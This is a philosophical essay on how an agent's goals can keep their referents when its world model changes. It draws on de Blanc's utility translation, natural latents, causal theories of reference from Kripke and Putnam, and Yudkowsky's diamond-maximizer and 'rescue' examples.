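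None of this matters to an agent that wants to be at the right end. But if its goal was to stand in the third of the four cells, the old utilities are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and U∘φ gives 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0 for the five new cells. The agent goes to the fourth new cell and values the third about half as much.

In the old corridor, cell 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. No cell in the new corridor is both. New cell 4 is one step from the right end and new cell 3 is two steps from the left, so each keeps part of the role. The program favours new cell 4 because the total compares the models one step at a time. A single step right from old cell 3 changes the sensor reading to "right end", and the same is true of new cell 4. No single step from new cell 3 changes the reading.

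This is one way to set the weights that a judgement of similarity needs, but the weights come from prediction, not from the agent's reasons for having the goal, and U plays no part in the choice of φ. Suppose one guard wants to stand in the third cell because it is one step from the exit at the right end. Another guard left a coat two steps in from the left end and wants to stand next to it. If neither guard's model represents the coat or the exit, both get the same φ and go to new cell 4. That suits the first guard, but the second guard's coat is in new cell 3. A referent-preserving translation would give new cell 3 a utility of 1 and new cell 4 a utility of 0, which reverses the ranking.

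The value of 0.496 is a compromise between two old cells, neither of which exists in the new model. It is also easy to misread as the expected utility of an agent that isn't sure whether it has reached the right cell, but an agent in the middle cell may know exactly where it is.

The reported maps also show how errors build up when an agent translates its own translations. Suppose an agent with the third-cell goal adopts the five-cell model, then returns to the four-cell one and uses φ⁻¹ to translate its current utilities. It now values old cell 3 at 0.856 and old cell 2 at 0.134, instead of the original 1 and 0. It still prefers the same cell, but less strongly, and each further round trip would weaken the preference more. This is a good reason for an agent to keep a record of its original goal.

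### What averages of old utilities leave out

One objection to U∘φ is that it can make an agent indifferent to distinctions it ought to care about. Suppose an agent thinks that a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its number. It then learns that each position is a row of ten smaller ones. If φ sends all ten small positions in a row to the same old position, the new utilities form a staircase: the agent gains nothing from most small steps and a whole unit from every tenth step. Signal engineers call this distortion aliasing. An agent that only wanted to get as far along the line as possible would presumably want every small step to be worth a tenth of a unit.

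The reply is that φ is stochastic, so it can shift gradually from one old position to the next, and the averages will then rise gradually too. The corridor supports this. If the four old cells had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, with the middle cell almost exactly halfway between its neighbours.

This shows that the procedure can avoid the staircase, but not that it always will. On the finer line, ten small steps may cover the distance of one old step, so the two models don't match step for step. Time steps of different sizes are among the problems De Blanc leaves to others. Another remedy is to require only that the new utilities in each row of ten average out to the old one, and then to choose the smoothest utility function that meets this condition. But a preference for smooth utility functions is a preference about preferences, and the agent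 or its designer has to supply it. It would be wrong for some goals. For example, a runner who cares only about crossing the finishing line has a utility function with one sudden jump, and smoothing it would misrepresent what the runner wants.

Averaging also keeps every new utility between the lowest and highest old ones, even when φ is stochastic. For example, an explorer might want to travel as far west as possible and have a map that ends at a coast. If the explorer learns of another continent beyond the sea, U∘φ can't assign any place on it a higher utility than the coast, so the explorer has no reason to sail. A translation that applied the original rule to the distance travelled would give the explorer a reason to cross. But to use it, the explorer must already know that the old places were valuable because of their distance, and the list of old utilities doesn't include that information.

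Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a translation that preserves such quantities exactly. They want to infer what people value from their feedback on AI behaviour. They define an ontology as a list of features and a rule λ that gives the strength of each feature in any possible course of events. A person's valuation is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that converts the strengths of the new features, λ̂, into those of the old ones, so that Ψλ̂ = λ for every course of events. For example, if the old feature was kilograms of fruit and the new features are kilograms of apples and of pears, Ψ adds the two. Someone who valued fruit at 2 per kilogram will then value apples and pears at 2 per kilogram each, and will judge every basket as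 before. But Ψ exists only if each old feature is a weighted sum of new ones, which is a demanding condition after a crisis. No such matrix exists for the third-cell goal if the only new features are the distances from the two ends of the longer corridor, because no weighted sum of them is 1 in one middle cell and 0 in all the others.

### Concepts that survive any suitable model

These methods all require the new model. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be sure in advance that one of its concepts will carry over, whatever model replaces the current one. Their answer concerns latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. They define a natural latent as a latent variable that meets two conditions.

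The first condition is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if they are independent once Λ is known. For example, let X₁ be a thousand flips of a bent coin and X₂ a thousand more. An observer can use the first batch to help predict the second, but only because the first batch is evidence of the coin's bias. Someone who already knew the bias would predict the second batch no better after seeing the first.

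The second condition, redundancy, requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own. In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. For example, a thousand flips reveal the bias of a coin quite accurately but not perfectly.

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any latent that is redundant across them. Intuitively, the mediator contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If X₁ and X₂ each determine a quantity on their own, they share the information about it, so the mediator must contain that information.

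They test the approximate version of this result on the coin. The median of each batch of flips shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians usually agree, though they may differ if the coin is nearly fair. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the bias and sees one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's median, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

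Their main theorem applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, the guarantee follows from the first theorem, because her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. The guarantee then requires Alice's latent to be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

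To apply this to goals, let Alice be an agent before a change of model and Bob the same agent afterwards. Suppose the goal depends only on a natural latent Λ, so the agent's utility is u(Λ). Some function g then computes Λ from the new model's latent Λ′, and the agent can use u(g(Λ′)) as its new utility function. This has the same form as U∘φ, but the agent can know that a suitable g exists before it has the new model. It still has to find g, and the theorem doesn't give a method for doing so.

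Temperature is the best example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two small regions that aren't too close together each contain enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one region give almost no information about those in the other, so temperature also approximately mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell argue this informally, without a calculation. If they are right, any later physics that explains how the regions are related must contain enough information to recover the temperature, and de Blanc's heating agent could then keep its goal under the new physics.

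The guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. This is a serious restriction, because an agent usually gives up a model after it makes false predictions. In the corridor, the old model predicts that three steps from the left end will bring the agent to the right end, and the new one predicts that they won't. But the models need to agree only about the observations that define the latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. A goal about a satellite's orbit might survive that change of theory because Newton's predictions about the orbit were nearly right. The goal of the believer who loses faith is less likely to survive if it concerned the part of the old view that made the false predictions.

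A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of some shared quantity and are independent given that value. The heights of two sisters don't meet this condition. They are correlated because the sisters have the same parents, but one sister's height isn't enough to work out the parents' genes. If someone's goal concerned the hidden cause of the resemblance, the heights alone would not guarantee that the goal would carry over into a better theory of heredity.

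### Structure without labels

De Blanc's procedure can't distinguish Earth from Twin Earth, because he requires that the labels of states make no difference to φ. That requirement is harmless for an agent that wants to stay at the right end of a corridor, but it matters for an agent that values H2O. Such an agent might have a model with two states, a tank full of H2O and an empty tank. It can fill or drain the tank, and its sensor shows whether the tank is heavy. If we replace "H2O" with "XYZ" throughout and leave every probability the same, the map that sends full to full and empty to empty makes de Blanc's total exactly zero, the lowest possible value. An agent that valued a full tank of H2O at 1 will now value a full tank of XYZ at 1.

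A role-preserving translation should do this, and doing so is a mistake only if the agent wanted H2O in particular. Natural latents don't help such an agent if it has only the observations available in 1750. Redundancy requires each observed part of the world to determine the latent, and nobody in 1750 could have determined a lake's chemical composition by looking at it or drinking from it.

In a later paper, Lewis drew a much more general conclusion from the same sort of replacement. Imagine a world exactly like ours except that a different property, "schmass", occurs wherever mass occurs here and does everything that mass does. Lewis argued that nobody could know which of the two worlds we live in. Replacing the names for fundamental properties in the final and complete theory of physics with variables gives a description that is true in both worlds, so no scientific evidence could show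 which one is ours. If he is right, someone who wanted mass itself to exist, and not just something that behaves like mass, could never find out whether they had what they wanted.

Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, replies that this argument needs an extra premise, which Lewis neither stated nor defended. The premise is that the old terms left in the description express only the structure of the world, meaning the pattern in which things have fundamental properties, whatever those properties are. Leuenberger finds this highly implausible, though he doesn't try to settle whether Lewis's conclusion is true. Lewis allowed the old vocabulary to include any word people already understood, and didn't exclude words such as "here" and "now", whose reference depends on where and when they are spoken.

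Such words let a functional definition make finer distinctions than φ. The description "the liquid that fills the lakes around here" picks out H2O when Oscar uses it and XYZ when his counterpart on Twin Earth does. An agent could therefore include a reference to its own surroundings in a goal's role. As Lewis noted, names such as "Moses" also point outside the minds of the people who use them, to whoever is at the start of the causal chain. When a role includes a clause like that, an agent can't find what fills the role by comparing two models, and has to investigate where its concept came from.

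## Holding the referent fixed: samples, causal history and the intended outcome

For a goal to keep its referent when the agent's world model changes, the referent can't depend on the agent's beliefs, because the change may overturn any of them. Causal theories of reference meet this condition. They connect a concept to a thing through the concept's history, and a person can be wrong about the thing and the history without breaking the connection.

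### Baptisms, chains and samples

These theories became popular around 1970 as alternatives to the description theory, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. *Reference* (Devitt, 1998) sets out an objection to every version of the description theory, which is that speakers often know too little, or get too much wrong, to supply a suitable description. Many people know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, which is true of others too, and some think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, but they still refer to Cicero and Einstein when they use those names.

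Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, offered a different picture. Someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, which he calls an initial baptism. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. A later speaker in the chain refers to whatever was originally named, even if the speaker can't describe it or remember who passed on the name. Suppose someone learned "Cicero" from people who were discussing the orator, but now thinks it came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Kripke's view, this person still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain rather than the speaker's memory of it. Kripke admitted that he had no full theory of which chains count. For example, a chain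 leads from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't referring to him.

In Putnam's Twin Earth story, samples take the place of the baptism in fixing what a word for a kind of stuff refers to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam (1975) counts something as the same liquid as a sample if it shares the sample's important physical properties. The tests people use to recognise water, such as looking at it and tasting it, only help them find standard samples. One bad sample doesn't change what the word refers to. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam explained that a teacher who points to a glass and says "This liquid is water" presupposes that it contains the same liquid as most of what people have called "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the teacher will take the definition back.

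Devitt adds that descriptions can't explain reference on their own. If "tiger" refers to tigers through descriptions such as "striped" and "carnivorous", something has to explain what those words refer to, and further descriptions only postpone the question. Lewis's functional definitions have the same problem, because they rely on old terms without explaining what those terms refer to. A causal link to a sample could provide the missing explanation.

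### Anchoring a goal to samples

An agent can anchor a goal in much the same way. Suppose it wants as much as possible of some kind of thing. Let D be a set of samples of that kind, and let R be the relation of being the same kind of thing. The agent's utility function is then

U(s) = u(amount in s of whatever bears R to D)

where u turns amounts into utilities, as before. The formula doesn't include any theory about the samples. To use it, the agent first stores a link to them, such as a lump of metal in a drawer or a record of where it saw one. It then uses its current world model to work out what the samples are and what else is of the same kind, and scores each state by the result. When the world model changes, the agent investigates the samples again and keeps everything else in the formula. Because it always goes back to the samples and never translates its last translation, it avoids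 the build-up of errors that occurred in the corridor.

An agent that holds the referent of "gold" fixed can correct its mistakes about what is gold without changing its goal. Suppose, as in Putnam's example, that some pieces of a metal, X, passed every test for gold that Archimedes had, although modern tests easily tell X from gold. In Putnam's view, X was never gold, and Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. Now imagine a treasurer of the time who wants as much gold as possible and has 100 kilograms of yellow metal in the vault, of which 10 kilograms are X. A better test would lower the treasurer's estimate of the gold in the vault, but the actual amount would still be 90 kilograms and the utility function would stay the same.

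Putnam's opponents held that "gold" means whatever passes the tests of the day. If the treasurer wanted gold in that sense, a better test would make 10 kilograms of metal stop counting as gold, so the treasurer would have a reason to stop anyone from inventing one. A treasurer who wants the same metal as the samples has a reason to pay for better tests, at least before buying more metal.

Putnam also thought that Archimedes would have accepted the correction. Someone could have shown him that X behaved unlike his other gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted, and even before hearing any modern theory he would have begun to doubt that X was gold. Putnam conceded that nobody can be certain how ancient Greek words worked.

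It is less clear which samples the agent should store. The handout *Kripke's theory of reference* gives a strict version of the theory, in which a use of a name refers to a thing if a chain of properly linked uses leads back to an initial baptism of that thing. It also mentions two counterexamples by Gareth Evans, one about babies mixed up shortly after birth and the other about Madagascar. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Europeans applied it to the island by mistake. A tourist who wants to visit Madagascar today wants to go to the island, but a travel agent who followed the chain back to the first baptism would book a trip to the mainland.

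Devitt answers that a name has many groundings. People keep encountering its bearer after the baptism, and each encounter grounds the name in that bearer again, so over time most of the groundings of "Madagascar" are in the island. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) defended a version of the causal theory designed to accommodate such switches in reference.

Many groundings protect an agent against a single bad sample, but they also allow its goal to drift. If a dishonest clerk replaced the treasurer's reference bars with X one at a time, eventually most of the samples would be X, and the treasurer would be collecting the wrong metal. An agent that wants to keep its original referent therefore needs to give its early samples extra weight, or at least remember which ones they were.

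### The diamond machine

AI researchers have described a similar aim. According to *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, frames the problem as how to make an agent optimise for the same external facts while its representation of the world changes. His test case is the machine that makes diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that he chose diamond because it is physically clear what counts as diamond. Any failure by the machine therefore can't be blamed on the vagueness of human values.

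The machine in the earlier version could consider only hypotheses in which atoms are basic. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a machine that is free to adopt nuclear physics and still fails. Its programmers give it examples of outcomes, each labelled with the amount of diamond it contains, and write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's first world model. The machine then develops a model that contains protons, neutrons and electrons but has no separate entry for atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

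Suppose the machine now gives the nuclear model a probability of 999,999 in a million. Every outcome in that model scores zero, so the machine's choices depend entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance, in which fundamental carbon atoms may exist. It would give up a warehouse of real diamonds for a slight chance of making one diamond out of atoms that almost certainly don't exist.

Soares suggests a remedy much like Putnam's account of samples. The machine keeps the labelled examples and uses its world-modelling methods to infer what the programmers were labelling. Whenever it finds a better model, it reinterprets the examples and attaches the labels to whatever the examples describe under that model. The example with a thousand carbon atoms becomes one with a thousand six-proton nuclei, and the machine goes on making diamonds. In 2015 Soares thought this promising but in need of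 new ideas before anyone could state it formally. One difficulty was that people rarely think about objects atom by atom, so the machine would have to find the right level of description as well as the right objects.

LessWrong discusses two ways for the machine to find diamond in a new model. One is to search for a structure in which things made of six of one part, six of another and six of a third are each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This is close to a functional definition, and it works only if the programmers can guess how the new model will represent carbon. The other is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This is closer to Kripke's causal chain because it depends less on what the programmers believe about diamonds.

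But a picture has many causes, including the camera and the photographer. LessWrong also describes a stranger problem called Christiano's hack. A machine that can reason about distant superintelligent machines might conclude that one of them is probably simulating it and its pictures. The most likely cause of the pictures would then be whatever the distant machine chose. As with Santa Claus, the causal chain has to be of the right sort, and nobody has specified exactly what sort that is.

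The machine could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would first have to identify them in the new model. If it thought programmers consisted of fundamental carbon atoms, and the new model had no such atoms, it would not find any programmers. One suggestion on LessWrong is that it might identify them as the causes of its own code. That description involves no chemistry, so a change in the machine's model of physics should affect it less than most descriptions.

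### Robot cats and the author of a theorem

The diamond machine's programmers were wrong about the structure of diamond but right about nearly everything that made them want it. Choosing what to preserve is harder when the mistake affects the reason for the goal.

Putnam imagined discovering that cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought people would then say that cats had turned out to be robots. The philosopher Jerrold Katz replied that we should instead conclude that there are no cats, and that "Cats are robots" would be an odd way of saying that the things we have been calling cats are robots. Putnam answered that this sort of explanation could excuse any sentence. He allowed that "There are no cats" would be correct if cats had been a collective hallucination, but in the robot case the things people have been stroking and feeding are real.

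Suppose a volunteer wants cats to fare well and puts out food for strays. If Katz is right, the goal has lost its referent. If Putnam is right, the goal is still about the creatures in the alley, but the volunteer's main beliefs about them, such as that they get hungry and feel pain, are false. A referent-preserving translation might then seem to have the volunteer look after machines for no reason.

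It need not, because "faring well" has a referent too. If the volunteer holds both referents fixed, the goal concerns the welfare of remote-controlled robots, which presumably have none. Feeding the cats and ignoring them then score the same, so the volunteer can stop. The translation goes wrong only if the goal refers to outward signs such as full bowls and clean fur, since robots can have those. To avoid this, the volunteer has to apply the method to every concept in the goal, including the concept of what makes the outcome good.

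Kripke's best-known example raises a different difficulty for the description theory. Kurt Gödel is famous for proving the incompleteness of arithmetic, roughly that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth about whole numbers. Kripke invented a story in which a man called Schmidt proved the theorem, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description theory, people in this story who know Gödel only as the person who proved the theorem are talking about Schmidt when they use Gödel's name. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong. In his view, they are talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

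Now suppose a donor who admires the theorem wants to honour its author and has commissioned a statue of Gödel. If the donor discovers the fraud and keeps the referent of "Gödel", the statue will depict the man who stole the theorem. Kripke's footnotes suggest a better answer. He grants that a speaker who uses the name may be mainly interested in whoever proved the theorem, and says that such a speaker will withdraw the original statement on learning the facts. The donor would likewise withdraw "I want to honour Gödel" and say that the statue was meant for the author. The donor's goal was always about the person who proved the theorem, so its referent was Schmidt, and the donor used the wrong name in stating it.

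A friend who wanted Gödel to have company in his old age would react differently. The friend might be shocked by the fraud, but would hardly feel that the visits had been meant for Schmidt. Both the friend and the donor could have said "I want to do something for Gödel", and on the causal theory the name refers to the same man both times. So the theory doesn't settle which of them has a goal about that man. That depends on what each would do after learning about Schmidt, which is part of the goal's conceptual role.

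Kripke says that anyone can decide to use "Gödel" for the man who proved the theorem, whoever he is. Most people don't use names this way, but someone writing down a goal for another agent could. The choice may matter in practice. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after Giuseppe Peano, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that readers ignored. A society that wanted to commemorate whoever discovered the axioms would do better to write "the discoverer" in its rules than "Peano".

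### What the samples are samples of

Samples also don't settle which kind a word refers to, because each sample belongs to many kinds. Devitt's example is the word "horse". The animals that people pointed to when they introduced the word were horses, but they were also mammals and vertebrates, and some were pets or investments. Something must explain why the word applies to all horses and not to all mammals. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is what makes someone name the animal as a horse rather than as a mammal.

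More samples only partly settle what a word refers to. If someone teaches "horse" by pointing to horses, and some of them are wild, the word can't mean "pet". But every horse is a mammal, so no number of horses will show that the word doesn't mean "mammal". Someone has to point to a cow and say "That isn't one", and even then countless other categories include all the horses shown so far and exclude the cow.

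Soares illustrates the machine-learning version of this problem with a well-known parable about software trained to detect tanks hidden in woods. The software performed extremely well on the photographs its makers had held back for testing, but badly on new ones. The makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, and the software had learned to recognise cloudy weather. A machine that learns a goal from examples could make the same mistake. Examples of happy people are also examples of human-shaped objects that claim to be happy, so a machine trained on them may build puppets. Soares would like such a machine to notice the ambiguity and ask about it, but he worries that it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation before it asked whether the people need brains.

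The best reply to the qua problem is to accept that the role must help fix the referent, but to keep its contribution small. In Putnam's account, a person who points also supplies a category, as in "this liquid" or "this animal", which Putnam calls a marker. The marker rules out readings such as "pet" or "investment". The relation R rules out more, because two things are the same liquid only if they agree in the important respects. These are normally what the stuff is made of and how its parts produce its familiar properties. Putnam's list of possible ingredients runs from elementary particles to earth, air, fire and water, so R doesn't depend on any one theory of matter and can stay the same even when several are replaced.

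The robot cats are a problem for this reply. If people introduced "cat" by pointing to "this animal", the marker "animal" was false, and Katz seems to have been right that the word refers to nothing. Putnam can say that markers can be corrected, just as samples can. He held that a definition by pointing has a series of fallback conditions that apply when its presuppositions fail. For "cat", a fallback might be "this kind of thing, whatever it is". But the speaker's use of the word again has to determine the order of the fallbacks.

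Importance also depends on people's interests, as Putnam acknowledged. Someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water, and chemical purity matters in a laboratory but not to a swimmer in Lake Michigan. So R can vary with the goal. LessWrong describes a case the diamond machine would face after discovering neutrons. A carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than a common carbon atom but forms the same chemical bonds. Whether it counts as carbon for making diamonds depends on whether the machine's goal concerns bonds or weight, and the labelled examples may not settle this. LessWrong concludes that redefining a goal's terms partly involves deciding what is valuable.

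*Implications of automated ontology identification* presents a puzzle that leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a machine could learn from a finite set of examples, all answers to objective questions, to classify every new case as people would want. If this required understanding human values, the information about those values must have come from somewhere other than the examples. One reader responded that it came from the assumption that a true boundary between the cases exists. That seems right, and for a goal the boundary is R. An agent that wants to hold a referent fixed must therefore also keep the part of the role that specifies in what respects new things must resemble the samples.

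### Attachments that outlast their reasons

Critics can also object that this approach preserves too much. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* describes a believer whose goals include helping the poor and going to church every Sunday, and who then loses her faith. The poor and the church still exist, so both goals keep their referents. Yet it would be strange for her to keep attending services just because the church is still there. In the thesis, she may decide that helping the poor is worthwhile for other reasons, such as the common good, and give up goals that no longer seem desirable.

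One reply is that churchgoing was only a means to her final goal. If she went to please God, the value of going was the value of pleasing God multiplied by the probability that going would do so. When she stops believing, that probability falls to zero, and she has no reason to go. An agent that translates only its final goals, then works out again how to achieve them, will drop many outdated attachments without any special rule.

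This doesn't help when the attachment is itself a final goal. In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke says that we could conceivably discover that the Queen was an automaton. If a bodyguard's final goal was to keep her from harm, the goal would still make sense after this discovery, because harm to an automaton could mean damage. A referent-preserving translation would then have the bodyguard risk death to protect a machine.

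Most people can treat translating a goal and endorsing it as separate steps, and they need an accurate translation to decide well whether to endorse it. The bodyguard, for example, first works out that the goal is about an automaton and then decides whether to keep it. But a machine that simply takes the action with the highest score, like the one Soares describes, has no second step. Its designer would have to write the reasons into the goal, for instance by making the Queen's safety count only if she can suffer. Each such condition is another piece of conceptual role that the machine must translate, and a designer who added enough of them would again be identifying the Queen by a description.

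It is also not always a fault for an attachment to outlast the belief that started it. If the parents in Evans's example of the switched babies learned of the switch ten years later, they would probably go on loving the child they had raised, and few people would tell them that they ought to transfer their love to the other one.

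## When the referent turns out not to exist

Parents who learn that their baby was switched still have a child to love, but other discoveries show that the object of a goal never existed. In those cases, as with the missing sister, only the goal's role remains. Before deciding how to respond, the agent has to work out whether the referent really doesn't exist, which can be surprisingly hard.

### Warmth and caloric fluid

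In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and a false feeling of warmth would not satisfy them. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When these people picture particles bouncing around, however fast, they feel none of the pleasure of a warm day. Some of them despair, concluding that heat does not exist and that hot water merely tricks their nerves.

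Yudkowsky thinks that people who stop caring about heat when they learn it consists of moving particles have confused a fact with a recommendation. Physicists discovered that heat isn't basic, but they didn't discover that people should care about heat only if it is. Feeling no pleasure at the thought of particles proves little, because people's emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth has no parts. Someone who learns that socks consist of woven threads still believes they are wearing socks. Arbital therefore recommends that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. Yudkowsky calls this transfer a rescue. Since people can't rewire their emotions, he suggests that they imagine warmth whenever they think of the particles.

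This rescue is easy because the referent existed all along. "Warmth" referred to something that fires and summer afternoons have in common, and the physicists found out what it was, so the people in the story can go on preferring summer to winter.

Suppose that one of them had studied chemistry in the 1780s and learned that heat was caloric, a weightless, self-repelling fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. This chemist decided that caloric was what made warmth good. Physicists later showed that there is no such fluid. Yudkowsky suggests that the closest thing to it might be electricity. If so, a chemist determined to rescue the goal would fill the house with charged batteries every winter.

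Everyone involved could have pointed to the same hot kettle as a sample, so it isn't obvious why one discovery should reveal the object of the first goal but show that the object of the chemist's goal doesn't exist. Kitcher (1982) offers an explanation in *Genes*. In his theory, what a speaker refers to on a particular occasion depends on the best explanation of why the speaker said it, which depends in turn on the speaker's intentions. A scientist may intend to refer to a natural kind and be ready to drop any description that doesn't fit it. On another occasion, the same scientist may intend to refer to whatever fits a description, even if that isn't a natural kind. People who value warmth would drop a mistaken description of it. The chemist made the description part of the goal, so without the fluid, the goal has no object.

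The word "caloric" doesn't show what a person intended by it. Many people who used it in 1790 probably meant whatever makes hot things hot, and would have stopped believing in the fluid if someone had shown them the evidence. If one of them wanted more caloric in the bedroom, the new physics explained what they had wanted.

Even the chemist may have a better option than batteries. *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, by Schurz and Votsis, finds substantial structural continuity between the caloric theory and the kinetic theory that replaced it. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones, just as caloric was supposed to. If this part of the role matters more than being a fluid, the nearest role-filler is the energy of the moving particles, and the chemist can go on lighting fires. The goal would still change in one respect, because believers in caloric held that nobody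 could create or destroy it. Someone who wanted to maximize the caloric in the world could therefore do nothing about the total, whereas anyone can add to the disordered motion of particles by rubbing their hands together.

### Disappearance by degrees

A term can also refer to something on some occasions and to nothing on others. Kitcher first presented his theory in 1978, using the chemist Joseph Priestley as his case study. Priestley believed that a flame in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more of the phlogiston that the flame gives off. In the 1770s he heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned very brightly. He inferred that the gas was air without its phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a great deal of it, and called it "dephlogisticated air". Strictly speaking, nothing fits that description, because there was never any phlogiston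 to remove. Yet the gas was oxygen, and it seems perverse to deny that Priestley was talking about it when he reported how it felt to breathe.

On Kitcher's theory, the phrase "dephlogisticated air" doesn't need a single referent. Each use goes back to an initiating event, in which someone either encountered a thing or decided to mean whatever fitted a description. Priestley's remarks about breathing the gas go back to his encounter with it, so they are about oxygen. When he used the phrase to mean whatever is left after phlogiston leaves the air, he referred to nothing. Kitcher calls the set of events that can initiate uses of a term its reference potential. A discovery may remove some of these events and leave others, so a term can lose its referent gradually.

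Likewise, some goals stated with a term survive the discovery that its referent doesn't exist, and others don't. Suppose a doctor and a reformer in Priestley's time both wanted "dephlogisticated air." The doctor wanted it for a patient with weak lungs, while the reformer wanted to turn the whole atmosphere into it by removing the phlogiston. The doctor's goal survives as a goal about oxygen, because the doctor wanted the gas in a particular bottle. The reformer's goal has lost its object, because there is no phlogiston to remove.

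Critics of Kitcher object that nobody can reliably tell which uses of a term refer and which don't. Priestley thought the gas he had collected and air without phlogiston were the same thing, so he could easily have meant both in one sentence. This is a serious problem for historians, who have only his words and actions, but less so for an agent examining its own goals, because the agent can consider what it wants now that it knows the truth. The doctor would presumably keep the bottle. But someone who hesitated might find that the original goal never determined the answer.

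Other goals survive because the old theory got some causes and effects right. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory partly captured the causal structure of the world, and that some of its central terms can count as referring. The theory's supporters were right, for instance, that burning and rusting are similar processes. A blacksmith who kept iron sound by painting it, believing that the paint held phlogiston in, was really keeping oxygen out and could go on using the same paint. The paper concludes that whether theoretical terms refer isn't the key issue for scientific realism. It matters more to a person with a goal, because a chemist who wanted a jar of phlogiston can't get one, even if the theory had some of the causal structure right.

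How many goals an agent loses also depends on how strict its standard for reference is. Putnam worried that if no scientific term from more than fifty years ago referred to anything, we should expect the same of today's terms. Cummiskey's *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* quotes this worry and links it to whether causal theories can explain why some terms fail to refer. An agent with a very strict standard would have to expect to lose nearly all its goals. But if a term referred to whatever caused people to start using it, hardly any term would be empty. "Zeus" might refer to the electrical discharges that cause thunder, and a priest's goal of pleasing Zeus would then be a goal of pleasing those discharges.

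### Three responses to a missing God

Yudkowsky distinguishes three responses to a referent that really does not exist. His example is someone who believes in divine command theory, the view that to be good is to be wanted by God, and then concludes that there is no God.

The former believer could keep the goal as it was and accept that nothing will satisfy it. This preserves the goal's role and avoids presenting a substitute as the original. But if goodness requires God's approval and God does not exist, helping a stranger and robbing one are both worth nothing, so the goal gives no guidance.

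An agent that maximises expected utility might not change its behaviour. Suppose the former believer still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that God exists, and obeying a commandment is worth 1 if God exists and 0 if not. Obeying then has an expected utility of 0.000001, and disobeying has 0. If the former believer has no other goals, they keep obeying every commandment, for the same reason that the diamond machine gave up real diamonds.

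The former believer could instead attach the goal to whatever comes closest to filling God's role, perhaps by obeying a king, a church or a sacred book. This preserves the habit of obedience and much of daily life. But the believer obeyed God because God was supposed to be perfectly wise and good, and no king is. Lewis said that a theoretical term refers to the nearest candidate only if that candidate is near enough, and the same condition applies to the believer's goal.

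A subtler version of this response replaces what God wants with what God would want if God existed. This keeps nearly all the commandments without requiring anything to exist to fill the role. However, believers already disagree about what God wants, and without God, nobody could settle the matter. It is also unclear why an imaginary being's wishes should have authority over anyone, although people do take fictional characters as role models.

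On Arbital, Yudkowsky favours a response he calls "rewind and rescue". The person goes back to the attitudes that came before the false theory and attaches them to the new model. The chemist gives up caloric and goes back to enjoying warmth. The former believer stops equating goodness with God's wishes and starts again from feelings such as pity for the hungry and disgust at cruelty. Both admit a mistake, which seems better than stretching a false theory to fit the world. Yudkowsky grants that all three responses are consistent, so his case for rewinding rests on its appeal to someone who hasn't yet chosen.

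Rewinding can also go wrong, because a person who discards everything that grew out of a mistake may discard things worth keeping. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology helped to inspire opposition to slavery. Some people concluded that everyone has rights because they believed God had created all souls equal. Most people who give up the belief about souls would still want to keep the belief in rights. Babies aren't born with that belief, and someone who started over from raw feelings might not arrive at it again.

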